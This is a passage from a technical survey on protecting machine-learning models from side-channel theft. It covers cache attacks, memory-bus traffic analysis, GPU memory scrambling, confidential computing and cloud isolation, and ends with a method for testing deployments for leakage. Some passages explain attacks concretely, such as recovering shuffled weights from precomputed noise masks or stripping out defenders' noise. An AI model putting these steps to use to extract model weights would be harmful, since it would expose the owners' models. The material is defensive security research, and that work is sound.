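### Code that runs the same way for every value

Some attacks recover weights because a program takes different paths for different values. Programmers can remove this leak with data-oblivious code, whose branches, loop lengths and memory addresses don't depend on secret values. For example, the program can run both of two routines and select one result with an instruction that behaves the same way in either case, rather than jumping to one routine. An exponential function written this way would close the leak that Spielman and colleagues found in sigmoid and tanh,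 but every call would then compute every path.

Table lookups are harder to hide, because the address reveals which entry the program uses. The program can read the whole table every time, or use oblivious RAM (ORAM), which makes extra reads and writes and regularly shuffles the data.

*TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to training networks with output layers of up to hundreds of thousands of neurons. The system runs inside Intel TDX, a trusted execution environment for whole virtual machines. To reduce computation, it activates only the neurons likely to respond strongly to an input. The host could learn about the input by watching which neurons the program fetches, so the system makes those fetches oblivious.

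TENNOR processed each training batch 13 to 470 times faster than a version built on Path ORAM, a general-purpose form of ORAM. One training run fell from 208 hours to about 26 minutes. Both systems are protected, so these figures don't measure how much protection slows ordinary training.

Qu and colleagues exclude timing attacks and don't claim that the program remains fully oblivious after a compiler optimises it. They also treat the positions of non-zero inputs as public, and estimate that hiding them would add at most 0.07% to the running time.

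An ordinary classifier answering requests would gain little from the oblivious code that TENNOR uses to protect training, because dense matrix multiplication already accesses the same addresses whatever the weights are. Matrix sizes would remain visible, since oblivious code only has to behave identically for secret values of the same length. A network with more layers can still take more steps, so DeepRecon and Cache Telepathy would still work. Oblivious code is worth the overhead mainly for a model that uses sigmoid or tanh inside a trusted execution environment, or one that skips work depending on its input.

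### Padding the layers

To hide a network's structure, a defender has to make different structures look alike, for instance by padding small layers with unused filters. This quickly adds a lot of computation. An early layer of ResNet-50 has 64 filters, while the widest layers with filters of the same size have 512. Padding the early layer to 512 filters multiplies its arithmetic by eight, along with that of the next layer, which now receives eight times as many channels. Lighter padding adds less computation, but it leaves the attacker with a structure close to the real one, which may be nearly as useful.

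Padding also fails on some accelerators. *SparseLock* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2023) discusses HuffDuff, an attack on chips that compress data by leaving out zeros. The attacker submits images with a single non-zero pixel and measures the traffic from each layer. A pixel near the edge of the image affects fewer outputs than one in the middle, and how far from the edge this difference extends reveals the filter width. Filters padded with zeros add nothing to the compressed output, so they don't disturb the measurement. Shrivastava and Sarangi compared seven earlier accelerator protections and judged that none stopped this kind of attack.

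On a CPU running dense matrix multiplication, padding would still mislead an attacker, because the library multiplies zeros like any other numbers.

### Constant-rate memory traffic

An accelerator's memory use varies from layer to layer. Banerjee and colleagues removed this pattern by making the accelerator send equal-sized memory requests at equal intervals. When the model needed less data, the accelerator filled the gaps with fake requests, and when it needed more, the model had to wait. Software then chose new tile sizes to suit the fixed rate of 200 MB per second.

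The table shows how many of the attacker's reported layer boundaries were real. In both cases, the team set the detector to find every boundary.

| Network | Real boundaries among those reported, ordinary traffic | Real boundaries among those reported, constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 100% | 3% |
| VGG-11 | 100% | 1% |
| VGG-16 | 100% | 0.011% |
| ResNet-18, 34 and 50 | 33% to 72% | Detector failed |

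On VGG-16, the attacker would have to find the 11 real boundaries among about 100,000 reported ones. The protection slowed the models by 14.6% on average and 19.3% at worst.

An attacker can still measure how long the model runs when traffic is constant. At a fixed rate, the running time gives the total amount of data moved, real and fake, which could help the attacker tell a small known network from a large one. The defender could hide this by making every run last the same time or by also sending fake requests between runs, but both would use more time or bandwidth. The protection also required changes to the accelerator, which the team had built on a reprogrammable chip, so a customer can't install it on a commercial GPU.

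Banerjee and colleagues also considered using the same tile size for every layer, which needs only software. Of the 800 tile settings they measured for each network, the median took roughly 1.2 times as long as the best, and some took 1.6 to 2 times as long. They didn't report running their attack against this defense. Constant-rate traffic looks like the better choice where the hardware allows it.

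### Fixed-size bins

An attacker on the memory bus may see addresses as well as the amount of traffic. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024) presents an accelerator designed to resist such an attacker, even one who chooses the inputs and repeats the measurements. The accelerator compresses tiles of data and packs them into bins of equal size. It reads and writes only whole bins, and spends the same time on each. A tile can run over from one bin into the next, and some bins contain empty space, so the bin boundaries don't line up with the layer boundaries.

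The traffic that the attacker measures for a layer is then

*Y* = *C* · *X* + *N*

Here *X* is the real amount of data, *C* is the fraction left after compression, and *N* is the added empty space. The compression depends on data and weights that the attacker doesn't know. The settings that control *N* are kept with the encrypted model, so the owner can change them if they leak.

Shrivastava and Sarangi estimate that an attacker facing NeuroPlug, their protected chip design, would still have about 10<sup>26</sup> possible structures to consider for AlexNet and 10<sup>70</sup> for VGG-16. NeuroPlug ran about 15% faster than DNNCloak, an earlier protected design. These results come from simulation, and the chip is not for sale.

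The large totals measure only how hard it would be to rebuild an unknown network. An attacker who suspects that the victim runs one of ten public models has to compare ten possibilities rather than 10<sup>70</sup>. NeuroPlug also doesn't hide the existence of shortcut connections, and it leaves out cache attacks because the accelerator doesn't use the CPU's caches.

### Decoys and altered networks

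Flush+Reload detects calls to a library function but not which program made them. Hong and colleagues used this to defend against their own attack, DeepRecon. While ResNet-50 ran, a second process trained a tiny network with the same library, so the attacker counted calls from both networks.

They also tried altering ResNet-50 itself, changing three of its 16 blocks. They added layers that keep the data the same size, and they split some shortcut connections into separate paths, one of which the program chose at random on each run.

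| Protection | Total error in the attacker's counts | Running time | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 17.88 s | n/a |
| Decoy with one convolution | 1,282 | 23.79 s | 33% |
| Decoy with one convolution and one ReLU | 1,612 | 23.85 s | 33% |
| Decoy with two convolutions, two ReLUs and a merge | 2,211 | 26.26 s | 47% |
| Altered ResNet-50 | 29 | 24.03 s | 34% |

The totals overstate how well the decoys hid the network. With the simplest decoy, the attacker counted 369 convolutions instead of 53 and 688 merges instead of 16. But the attacker also counted 47 ReLU activations, close to the true 49, and the numbers of pooling and fully connected layers hardly changed. The ReLU count was the most informative in the team's identification tests. An attacker who ignored the implausible counts could probably still have recognised ResNet-50.

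The larger decoys also corrupted the ReLU count, but left the pooling and fully connected layers visible. The counts of those layers alone can distinguish a ResNet, which has one max-pooling layer and one fully connected layer, from VGG19, which has five max-pooling layers and three fully connected layers. A good decoy therefore has to call every function that helps identify the network, including those the real model rarely uses.

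Altering the network added about as much overhead as the simplest decoy but caused far fewer errors in the attacker's reconstruction. The error count also doesn't reflect that the altered network does the same job as the original, so an attacker who recovers it exactly still gets a working, if slightly wasteful, structure.

### How attackers remove noise

A network's structure stays the same from run to run while random noise changes, so an attacker can reduce the noise by averaging many recordings. The noise shrinks with the square root of the number of recordings, so averaging 100 of them cuts it to a tenth.

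Averaging repeated measurements doesn't remove the mean of the defender's noise, but the attacker may be able to subtract it. Shrivastava and Sarangi give an example based on VGG-16, whose first layer takes in 150,528 values. If a protection adds noise with a mean of 22,400, the attacker's average settles at 172,928. If the designer built the same mean into every chip, anyone who knows the design can subtract it to get the true size. If the noise is sometimes zero, the attacker doesn't need to know the mean, because the smallest measurement is the true size.

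Attackers can also detect fake activity. One protection added 784 dummy writes to a layer's 1,568 real writes, but the next layer never read the dummy data, so an attacker could tell it apart from the real data. DNNCloak avoids this mistake by having later steps read the dummy data and write it back, but an attacker can see that the values don't change, even when they're encrypted. The attacker can also rule out unlikely layer sizes, since real ones are usually a square number multiplied by the number of channels.

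Shrivastava and Sarangi report breaking all six earlier accelerator protections they examined, with at most 60,000 runs each. They estimate this would take no more than 8 to 10 hours on real chips. They were promoting a rival design, so independent tests would make the claim more convincing, but the weaknesses they describe follow from how the protections work.

An attacker who uses a trained classifier can also train it on recordings that contain the noise, which he can make by running the same decoy on his own machine. In the time-slicing attack by Kim and colleagues, background programs interfered much less if the attacker had trained with the same number of them. Hong and colleagues didn't test their decoys against an attacker who had retrained his classifier this way. They suggest changing the decoy over time, which would make his recordings less useful.

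Noise protects best when the attacker can make only a few observations, as when a private model runs briefly on machines that keep changing. It protects less well when a public service runs the same network all day, because the attacker can make as many observations as they want.

### Scrambling weights in GPU memory

Unlike the cache defences, CloakLM (Jain and colleagues) is designed to protect weights from an attacker who copies raw GPU memory or records PCIe bus traffic from outside the software that runs the model. This attacker gets the actual bytes but has to work out which belong where. That is normally easy, because frameworks store each block of weights contiguously and load the layers in order.

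CloakLM removes these clues in software by loading the layers in a random order and scattering their 2 MB memory pages around the GPU's physical memory. The model's program still uses an orderly layout, because the GPU translates its addresses. CloakLM also fills idle time on the PCIe bus with harmless traffic to slow down anyone copying data over it.

In the default layout of a Llama model with 8 billion weights, 91% of the address ranges sat in contiguous physical memory. CloakLM cut this to 2.4%. Jain and colleagues then tried to rebuild models from memory dumps by reordering the pieces until the model gave a known correct answer. They rebuilt up to 11 GB of a model in about eight hours without CloakLM, but couldn't rebuild even 64 MB in that time with it. A model of that size fills 32 pages, which can be arranged in more than 10<sup>35</sup> orders.

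If the company adapted its model from a public one, an attacker could compare each page with the public file and put the unchanged pages back in place without trying every order. The test doesn't cover this approach, or methods that match pages by the statistics of their weights. Jain and colleagues say they aim to make attacks harder, and accept that determined attackers may find a way round the defence.

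The team could only emulate Hermes, the PCIe attack, because it needs special hardware. Shuffling the layers reduced a stolen two-category classifier's accuracy from about 90% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The extra bus traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 GB from 45 seconds to more than eight minutes, which is still short.

Running the protected models took no measurable extra time. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte with the extra bus traffic, and scattering the pages took about 1.5 seconds per GPU. An operator can scatter the pages again while the model runs, but doing this too often slows the model.

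CloakLM doesn't hide the model's structure, and Jain and colleagues exclude timing and cache attacks. The defense also fails against an attacker who can read the GPU's address tables. An ordinary GPU program that uses Rowhammer to gain control of all GPU memory, as in GPUBreach, could probably read them. CloakLM is therefore a poor choice for a company worried about a program on the same machine.

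### Detecting an attack in progress

An operator can also look for signs of an attack. Flush+Reload and Prime+Probe cause unusual numbers of cache misses, which the processor's performance counters record. Mohammadi and colleagues describe detectors that feed these counts to a trained classifier and raise an alert or stop the suspicious program.

Most work on detecting cache attacks concerns attacks on encryption. A neural network moves far more data through the caches than encryption does, so its normal activity could trigger false alarms or mask an attack. An alert may also come too late, since DeepRecon can identify a network from a single run. Detection is more useful against attacks that need hours of measurements.

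### Choosing by threat and budget

Private libraries add so little overhead that any operator whose model shares a machine with other people's code should use them. Cache partitioning is the next priority if the model runs on a CPU and the operator controls the host. The other protections are worth considering only for the threats in the table.

| Threat | Protection | Cost | Available now? | What stays exposed |
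|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another user or container on the same operating system, using Flush+Reload | Private library files that others can't read; de-duplication off | Memory for the extra copies | Yes | Prime+Probe and memory contention |
| A program on the same processor chip, using Prime+Probe | Cache partitioning, with private libraries | Less cache for every program | Yes, on processors with CAT, if the host's operator sets it up | Memory contention, running time and possibly the cache directory |
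| Flush+Reload, where the operator can't separate the libraries | A decoy process that changes over time | 33% to 47% slower in the 2018 test | Yes, but the defender has to build it | The model, to a patient or retrained attacker |
| A host that recovers weights from activation functions | Data-oblivious versions of those functions | Extra work in each call | Yes, but the developer has to write or adopt them | The structure |
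| Someone measuring an accelerator's memory bandwidth | Constant-rate traffic | 14.6% slower on average | Prototype only | Total running time |
| Someone reading addresses on an accelerator's memory bus | Fixed-size bins, as in NeuroPlug | A new chip | Simulation only | Shortcut connections and power use |
| Someone copying GPU memory or PCIe traffic from outside the model's software | CloakLM | About 1.1 s per GB when loading, plus 1.5 s per GPU | Research software | The structure, and the weights if the attacker can read the address tables |
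| A program on the same GPU | None of the above; the operator has to separate the programs | Depends on the method | Depends on the GPU | Depends on the method |

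## Isolation by the cloud provider

A cloud customer usually can't change the host's hardware or partition its cache, but it can choose how much it shares with other customers. The table lists the common options, roughly from most to least isolated. A customer may need two options, because a model on its own GPU still depends on a CPU that other customers may be using. The virtual machine rows follow Amazon's published terms, and other providers' terms may differ.

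| Option | What other customers can't use | Channels still open to other customers |
|---|---|---|
| Dedicated physical host | Any part of the machine | Links to other machines, if it has any |
| Whole GPU | The GPU's computing units, caches and memory | Host memory, links between GPUs, and whatever the CPU option leaves open |
| Virtual machine that fills a processor chip | That chip's cores and caches | Parts outside the chip, such as GPU links |
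| MIG partition | The partition's computing units, L2 cache banks and memory controllers | Some address-translation hardware, card-wide sensors and, between containers, the driver |
| Ordinary virtual machine | Its cores, L1 and L2 caches and memory pages | Last-level cache (Prime+Probe) and memory contention |
| "Burstable" virtual machine | Its core at the same moment, and its memory pages | The same as for an ordinary virtual machine |
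| Serverless function in a small virtual machine | Its memory; core sharing depends on the provider | Last-level cache and memory contention |
| Container on a shared operating system | Its private memory | All of the CPU channels, including Flush+Reload if the containers share library files |

### A whole machine, a whole chip or a few cores

AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* describes the isolation that Amazon's cloud customers can expect. The strongest options are Dedicated Hosts and Dedicated Instances, which allow only one customer at a time to have virtual machines on a physical host, so no other customer can run an attack from the same machine. The model is still exposed to the provider, to anyone who can physically measure the hardware, and to any untrusted code that the customer runs on the same host.

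A customer can get much of this protection on the CPU by choosing the right size of virtual machine. EC2 exposes the layout of the processor's cores and caches to each virtual machine, so the customer can work out which sizes don't share a last-level cache. On a typical Intel server with two processor chips, a virtual machine half the largest size has this cache to itself. Other customers then can't use Prime+Probe through the last-level cache, even if they share the host.

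EC2 gives even smaller ordinary virtual machines their own cores for as long as they run on a host, and it never shares their memory pages with another customer's machine. This prevents Flush+Reload, which needs shared pages, as well as attacks through the L1 and L2 caches. The older A1 type is an exception for L2 attacks because customers share its L2 cache, which is also its last-level cache.

AWS says that some instance sizes can share last-level cache lines "non-simultaneously". That restriction offers little protection against Prime+Probe, which doesn't need the attacker and victim to use a line at the same time. AWS also argues that most CPU side-channel attacks so far have needed a shared core, which is a fair reason to isolate cores first. But Cache Telepathy and DeepCache can work from another core through the last-level cache, and Zhao and colleagues attacked encryption code across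 cores on Google's cloud.

Burstable virtual machines, such as Amazon's T3 type, cost less because the provider sells more processor time than it has. Two customers can take turns on one core, and the hypervisor (the software that runs the machines) clears the earlier customer's traces from the core at each switch. It may also move a machine to a different core, which would interrupt a long side-channel recording. Neither measure divides the last-level cache between machines running at the same time on different cores.

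AWS runs its serverless products, Lambda and Fargate, on Firecracker, which puts each workload in a small virtual machine. This separates workloads better than plain containers do, but AWS's promise of permanently assigned cores covers EC2 machines. The most recent demonstrations that an outsider can run code on the same host as a chosen victim were also on serverless platforms.

Some customers worry more about attacks from their own plug-ins or users' jobs than from other customers. Nitro Enclaves, a feature of EC2, creates a separate virtual machine using part of an existing one's memory and at least one of its full cores. A model in an enclave doesn't share memory pages or a core with the customer's other programs, so a plug-in can't use Flush+Reload against it. The model and the plug-in may still share a last-level cache, since an enclave gets the same isolation as any other EC2 virtual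 machine on that processor.

### A whole GPU or a partition

Providers can assign an entire GPU to one virtual machine, an arrangement called pass-through. No other customer's program then runs on the GPU, which rules out attacks that rely on time slicing, concurrent kernels or shared address translation. The remaining channels are the links between GPUs and the server's main memory, where published attacks haven't recovered a network's layers.

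MIG can split one GPU into as many as seven partitions. NVIDIA says that one customer "cannot impact the work or scheduling" of another. The stated benefits are predictable speed and fault containment, which require separating the parts that carry heavy traffic. MIG does this well, but a side channel can use much smaller parts, such as the page-migration counters that Nazaraliyev and colleagues found shared between partitions.

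Isolation also depends on how the provider delivers a MIG partition, because containers share a driver. MIG also works with virtual machines and NVIDIA's virtual GPU software, so a customer should ask which of these it is buying and whether other tenants can read the card's power and temperature sensors.

### What confidential computing encrypts

Confidential computing means running programs in trusted execution environments. On current server processors, the protected unit is usually a whole virtual machine. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP and Intel's is called TDX.

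In its white paper on SEV-SNP, AMD (2020) describes two protections. The processor encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key, so a hypervisor that reads the memory sees only ciphertext. The processor also prevents tampering, so a virtual machine that reads one of its private pages gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. AMD asks the customer to trust only AMD's hardware and firmware and the virtual machine itself. It assumes that the hypervisor, the host's startup software, device drivers and other virtual machines may all be malicious and working together.

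GPUs joined this scheme with NVIDIA's Hopper generation. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe how a protected virtual machine comes to trust a GPU:

1. The GPU starts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed.
2. The driver in the virtual machine and the firmware in the GPU agree on a secret key.
3. The GPU provides evidence that it is genuine and correctly configured, backed by a key built into the chip. Checking this evidence is called attestation.
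4. Programs can then run on the GPU. Data crosses the connection to the CPU in encrypted form, and the GPU decrypts it inside protected memory.

The encryption changes with every message, so the same weights sent twice look different. A PCIe analyser like the one in Hermes would record only ciphertext. On servers with several Hopper GPUs, traffic between the GPUs is unencrypted, but the newer Blackwell generation encrypts it.

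Confidential mode also turns off the GPU's performance counters because they could serve as a side channel. A developer mode turns them back on while leaving encryption active. The attestation evidence shows which mode is on, so a customer should reject a GPU in developer mode before loading a private model.

Attestation proves that the hardware, firmware and settings are the expected ones, but not that the model's code is free of leaks or that nobody else is using the server. NVIDIA's release notes, for example, describe several confidential virtual machines on one server, each with its own GPU. According to a forum discussion, *Intel TDX Security and Side Channels*, an Intel TDX attestation report does show whether the host has turned off hyper-threading, which lets two programs run on one core at once.

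It is unclear whether confidential mode works with MIG. According to an NVIDIA product page, Hopper and Blackwell GPUs isolate partitions with confidential computing, but the only modes Nertney and Mandakolathur list assign whole GPUs to one virtual machine. Before purchase, a customer who needs both should ask the provider for the exact GPU, driver and mode, and confirm them through attestation.

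### Why most side channels stay open

Confidential computing protects a model from someone who controls the host, such as a dishonest administrator or an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor. It doesn't remove side channels between customers, because an encrypted virtual machine still shares hardware with its neighbours. Its data takes up space in the last-level cache, so a neighbour can use Prime+Probe against it as before. The host can observe more than a neighbour can, because it controls when the virtual machine runs and where its memory sits.

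AMD states in its threat model that no hardware mechanism specifically prevents cache side channels such as Prime+Probe. It also excludes fingerprinting, which is identifying the program a virtual machine runs from its access patterns or performance counters. AMD justifies this exclusion by saying that "typically the most sensitive information is the data itself". It gives the example of a database, where the records matter more than the version of the database software.

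The comparison with a database works for a company that runs a public network on private records, but not for one whose network design is secret, because a fingerprint of the running code can reveal that design. Even when the network is public, an attacker who learns which one is running has a starting point for crafting misleading inputs.

Intel and AMD repeated their position in 2026, when researchers from the University of California San Diego, CISPA and Google published TDXRay. The tools let a malicious host trace a TDX virtual machine's memory accesses down to single cache lines. Intel's response, *TDXRay* (2026), describes the method as "architecturally permitted observation of shared microarchitectural resources" and says that software inside the protected environment can prevent the leak. AMD's *TDXRay* (2026) classes the techniques as known, documented and out of scope. It advises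 developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secret values and to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time doesn't depend on those values.

Spielman and colleagues, who recovered weights from an Intel SGX enclave, explain why this advice is hard to follow. Machine-learning frameworks take functions such as the exponential from standard libraries, which are written for speed. Cryptographic libraries have been checked for side channels for years, but machine-learning libraries have had far less checking. Even if a programmer carefully writes code without branches, the compiler may add them. Spielman and colleagues call for machine-learning code to be checked in the same way as cryptographic code.

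Code that follows the vendors' advice in full could protect the weights, but like other data-oblivious code, it would still expose the number and sizes of the layers.

Vendors fix some leaks. In a security announcement about attacks on TDX, Intel (2024) says it updated one protective feature that wasn't working as intended, but left the maintainers of leaky cryptographic libraries to repair their own code. AMD added protections to its Zen 5 processors. One, Ciphertext Hiding, addresses attacks that watch encrypted memory for repeated values, and another limits what the host can learn from performance counters, according to AMD's *SNPeek*. The processor generation therefore matters as much as the name of the security feature for a customer worried about the host.

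An honest provider can use cache allocation to protect a model from Prime+Probe attacks by neighbours, but this doesn't help a customer who doesn't trust the provider. Researchers showed that a malicious hypervisor could use cache allocation and bandwidth monitoring to spy on SEV-SNP virtual machines. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* again places this outside the threat model.

Customers have to take more on trust with GPUs. The section on side-channel attacks in NVIDIA's white paper covers the management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to service a server. Confidential mode stops this controller from reaching customers' data. The white paper's only measure against the kind of leak discussed here is to disable the performance counters. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports that the documentation is fragmented and that only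 the kernel module is open to inspection. Its researchers had to speculate about parts they couldn't test. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* also calls the system proprietary and difficult to inspect.

NVIDIA measured "minimal performance overheads" when running the language model Qwen 3.5 on Blackwell GPUs. A small image classifier does much less computing for each piece of data, so encrypting transfers could take up a larger share of its running time. An operator should measure the overhead with its own model.

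### Shielding only part of a model

Some companies need to run a model on a machine they don't control, with a GPU that has no confidential mode. Researchers have proposed doing a small part of the work in a trusted execution environment on the CPU and the heavy arithmetic on the unprotected GPU. Early designs protected only the most sensitive layers, so the others could be copied.

Newer designs scramble the weights on the GPU and keep the key inside the protected environment. The environment also has to hide the numbers it sends out, or the host could use them to work out the key. To multiply a private list of numbers *a* by a weight matrix *W*, it adds random noise *m* and sends the GPU *a* + *m*. The GPU returns (*a* + *m*)*W*, and the environment subtracts *mW* to get the answer. (The real designs also shuffle the order of the numbers.)

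Computing *mW* takes as much work as the multiplication the designer wanted to offload. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, measured the delay on a language model with 8 billion weights. The first word of an answer took 187 seconds with fresh noise, and 3.61 seconds when the environment prepared a few noise lists in advance and mixed them in new proportions each time. Across their tests, fresh noise was 37 to 55 times slower.

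The shortcut breaks the protection. With ten prepared lists *n*<sub>1</sub> to *n*<sub>10</sub>, every mask has the form

*m* = *α*<sub>1</sub>*n*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>*n*<sub>2</sub> + … + *α*<sub>10</sub>*n*<sub>10</sub>

Each list has 14,336 numbers, but the masks vary in only ten independent directions, even though the proportions *α* are random. An attacker who observes enough masks learns all ten directions, filters the noise out of everything that follows, and recovers the secret order of the weights. The attack always failed with fewer than ten samples and always succeeded once the attacker had identified all ten directions.

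Recovering one layer's secret order took about 6 minutes for the 8-billion-weight model and 101 minutes for one with 405 billion. The smaller model has 32 layers, so recovering the order of every layer would take at least three hours at that speed. The copy matched the original's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems and ran 13 times faster than the protected version. Preparing more noise lists only lengthened the attack in proportion, and using a random subset of them each time increased the number of samples the attacker needed.

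Saini and colleagues tested the attack on simulations of the published designs, including TransLinkGuard, not on a commercial product. Their attacker controls the host, sees everything that passes between the protected environment and the GPU, and already knows the network's structure. An ordinary cloud customer on the same machine has none of this access. The attack also assumes that the protected environment has no side channels, so it would work even if the vendors fixed every leak described above.

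A company with a small classifier can avoid the problem by running the whole network inside a confidential virtual machine on the CPU. ResNet-50's weights take up less than 100 MB, while current server processors offer gigabytes of protected memory. This approach would be slower than using a GPU, but it needs no masks. It would also keep the GPU's host from watching each layer, which partial shielding doesn't try to prevent.

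### Where side channels rank among the threats

Guidance on protecting weights focuses mostly on other defences. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report, lists side channels among 38 ways to steal a model. Its main recommendations include keeping copies of the weights in fewer places, giving fewer people access to them, and setting up programmes against insider threats. It also recommends confidential computing to protect weights while a model is running.

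SP 800-53, the general security catalogue of the American standards institute NIST, provides similar evidence. It includes a control for analysing covert channels, but none of its three standard baselines requires that control, even the one for high-impact systems. All three require organisations to manage user accounts. NIST wrote these baselines for information systems in general, so they are only indirect evidence about models.

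Anthropic said in 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This works because large models take a long time to copy. It wouldn't stop a side-channel attacker, whose recordings leave through his own account, but the speed of the side channel limits him in a similar way.

This order of priorities makes sense for protecting weights. A thief with a stolen password can copy the whole model file in seconds, while a leak of 1 kB per second would take about 27 hours to reveal ResNet-50's 97.8 MB file and years to reveal a large language model's. The order is less useful for protecting structure, which takes far less information to describe and isn't treated as the main asset in this guidance.

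### A worked choice for a small firm

A small firm that has trained its own image classifier and wants to serve it from a shared GPU first has to find out how the provider shares the GPU. If the provider uses time slicing, another tenant with ordinary rights may be able to identify the neural network while the firm trains it, and no published test rules out the same attack on a busy service. The firm should therefore choose between a MIG partition and a whole GPU.

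For a service that runs all year, each extra dollar per hour for a whole GPU instead of a partition adds $8,760 a year. At the $3 an hour that Yan and colleagues used in 2020, a whole GPU costs $26,280 a year. One of seven partitions, if priced in proportion, would cost about $3,750, so a GPU to itself would cost the firm about $22,500 more. These prices are only illustrative, and the firm should repeat the calculation with its provider's current list prices, which may not be proportional. It should also include smaller GPUs, since a classifier the size of ResNet-50 doesn't need a large one.

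If the classifier is a retrained version of a public network, the partition is probably enough. The attacks demonstrated across partitions identified a model from a list of known ones and didn't recover weights. The firm can reduce the risk of identification by asking for a separate driver, having the provider hide the power and temperature readings, and loading the model once instead of restarting it often. The $22,500 would do more good spent on controlling who can download the model file.

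A whole GPU is worth paying for if the network's design is the firm's product, or if the provider offers partitions only to containers that share a driver. The firm should then also choose a virtual machine that occupies an entire CPU chip, because another tenant on that chip could otherwise observe the part of the framework that runs on the CPU. If the firm also distrusts the provider, it needs confidential mode, and the documented modes require a whole GPU.

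## Testing a deployment for leakage

An operator can check whether a model leaks by running the model in one account and a spying program in another on a machine it owns. Unlike a real attacker, the operator knows which model is running and can score every guess. A cloud customer can do the same on a dedicated host, which keeps other customers out of the experiment. Song and colleagues tested their host-memory attack on hardware they owned or had rented under their own accounts, with no other tenants present.

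### Running the test

1. List everything the model shares with a neighbour: cores, caches, library files, memory controllers, parts of the GPU, and any sensors or counters the neighbour can read.
2. Choose about a dozen known models, including the deployed one and some close relatives. Run them on the real serving software, with the same library versions, batch sizes and compiler settings.
3. From an account with ordinary rights, record what a neighbour can measure while each model runs. Run the models in random order, restart them between recordings, and spread the work over several days.
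4. Train a classifier to name the model from some of the recordings, then score it on recordings from other days.
5. Turn the protection on, make new recordings, retrain the classifier on them and score it again.

The list in the first step has to match the actual machine. Song and colleagues confirmed which memory controller each GPU used before comparing placements. The attacker's reads slowed by 336 nanoseconds when the victim used the same controller and by 0.3 nanoseconds when the victim used the other one. A tester who got the placement wrong could easily have concluded that the server didn't leak.

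The test also needs two controls. In the first, the operator records one model under two labels. If the test's classifier distinguishes the labels better than chance, it has learned to tell recording sessions apart. The second control checks that a negative result isn't due to a broken recorder. The operator deliberately weakens the isolation, for instance by letting the spying program share library files with the model, and confirms that the test finds the leak.

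A company with a custom network should add variants of that network to the test that differ by one layer or by the width of one layer. If the classifier can tell the variants apart, the channel reveals structural detail, which a test that only identifies public models wouldn't show.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the test uses 13 models, as Hong and colleagues did for DeepRecon, with the same number of runs of each. Guessing would be right one time in 13, or 7.7% of the time. If the classifier is right on 15% of the held-out runs (runs it never saw in training), that is nearly twice the rate of guessing, but it may still be luck.

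With 26 held-out runs, 15% accuracy is about four correct answers, and guessing gets at least four about 14% of the time. Testers commonly accept a result only if guessing would match or beat it less than 5% of the time. The table uses the binomial distribution to show how often a test with that rule would detect a classifier whose true accuracy is 15%.

| Held-out runs | Runs per model | Correct answers needed | Chance of reaching that by guessing | Chance of catching a true 15% |
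|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2 | 5 | 4.5% | 35% |
| 65 | 5 | 10 | 2.6% | 52% |
| 130 | 10 | 16 | 4.2% | 84% |

About 130 held-out runs are enough to distinguish 15% accuracy from chance fairly reliably. Hong and colleagues used this many in each round of their test. A strong leak takes far fewer runs to detect. At DeepRecon's average accuracy of 90.5%, even 13 runs would leave little doubt that the deployment leaks.

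The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, so cutting one long recording into a hundred pieces doesn't produce a hundred runs. Song and colleagues had 532 half-second readings from one language-model test, but they treated the 20 requests as the main independent units. An operator who tests 20 channels with the rule above should expect about one false alarm and repeat any positive result on new recordings.

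A null result does not rule out a small leak. If the classifier gets 10 of 130 right, the usual 95% upper limit on its true accuracy is almost 13%. When an event never happens in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its true rate is roughly 3/*n*, known as the rule of three. So an attack that never recovers the exact structure in 130 runs might still have a true success rate of 2.3%.

An attacker may have a better classifier than the tester for inferring secrets from side-channel observations. *F-BLEAU* (2019), a method for estimating leakage, defines a system's leakage by the error of the ideal classifier, which makes the best possible use of each observation. The tester's classifier can't do better than the ideal one, so if it scores poorly, the cause may be the classifier rather than a lack of leakage.

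An attack that fails on single runs may still succeed over many. In one of Song and colleagues' tests, the victim's activity slowed the attacker's reads by about 6 nanoseconds on a baseline of 872. That was too little to see in individual reads, but taking the median over half a second made it detectable. If a public service runs the same model all day, the operator should also score the classifier on large groups of runs.

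### What the published measures mean

An operator comparing its results with published attacks will find that papers measure success in different ways.

| Measure | What a strong result shows | What it can hide | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-space reduction | The measurements rule out most structures | How the authors counted the start | The final number of candidates, and whether the true structure is among them |
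| Errors in the layer sequence | The attacker saw most layers | Which layers are wrong, and how much single runs vary | Sequences from single runs |
| Accuracy on a fixed list of models | The attacker can tell those models apart | What happens with any other model | The best score possible without measuring, and results on unlisted models |
| Share of weight bits recovered | The attacker learned something about the weights | Which bits, and in which layers | Results by bit position and by layer |
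| Substitute's accuracy | The copy does the task | How well a copy would do without the leak | The accuracy of a substitute trained without the leak |
| Agreement with the original | The copy usually gives the same answer | Behaviour on rare or difficult inputs | Agreement on inputs the original gets wrong |

Search-space reduction is the easiest measure to inflate. In the Cache Telepathy preprint, Yan and colleagues allow 352 versions of each convolutional layer (32 possible numbers of filters times 11 filter widths) and six sizes for each fully connected layer. Multiplying these options over all 16 layers of VGG-16 gives more than 10<sup>35</sup> starting candidates. The published paper counts only the five convolutional layers that differ from each other, which gives 352<sup>5</sup>, or 5.4 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Both versions leave the attacker with the same 16 candidates to try, so the attack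 appears to shrink the search by a factor of more than 10<sup>33</sup> in the preprint but about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> in the published paper.

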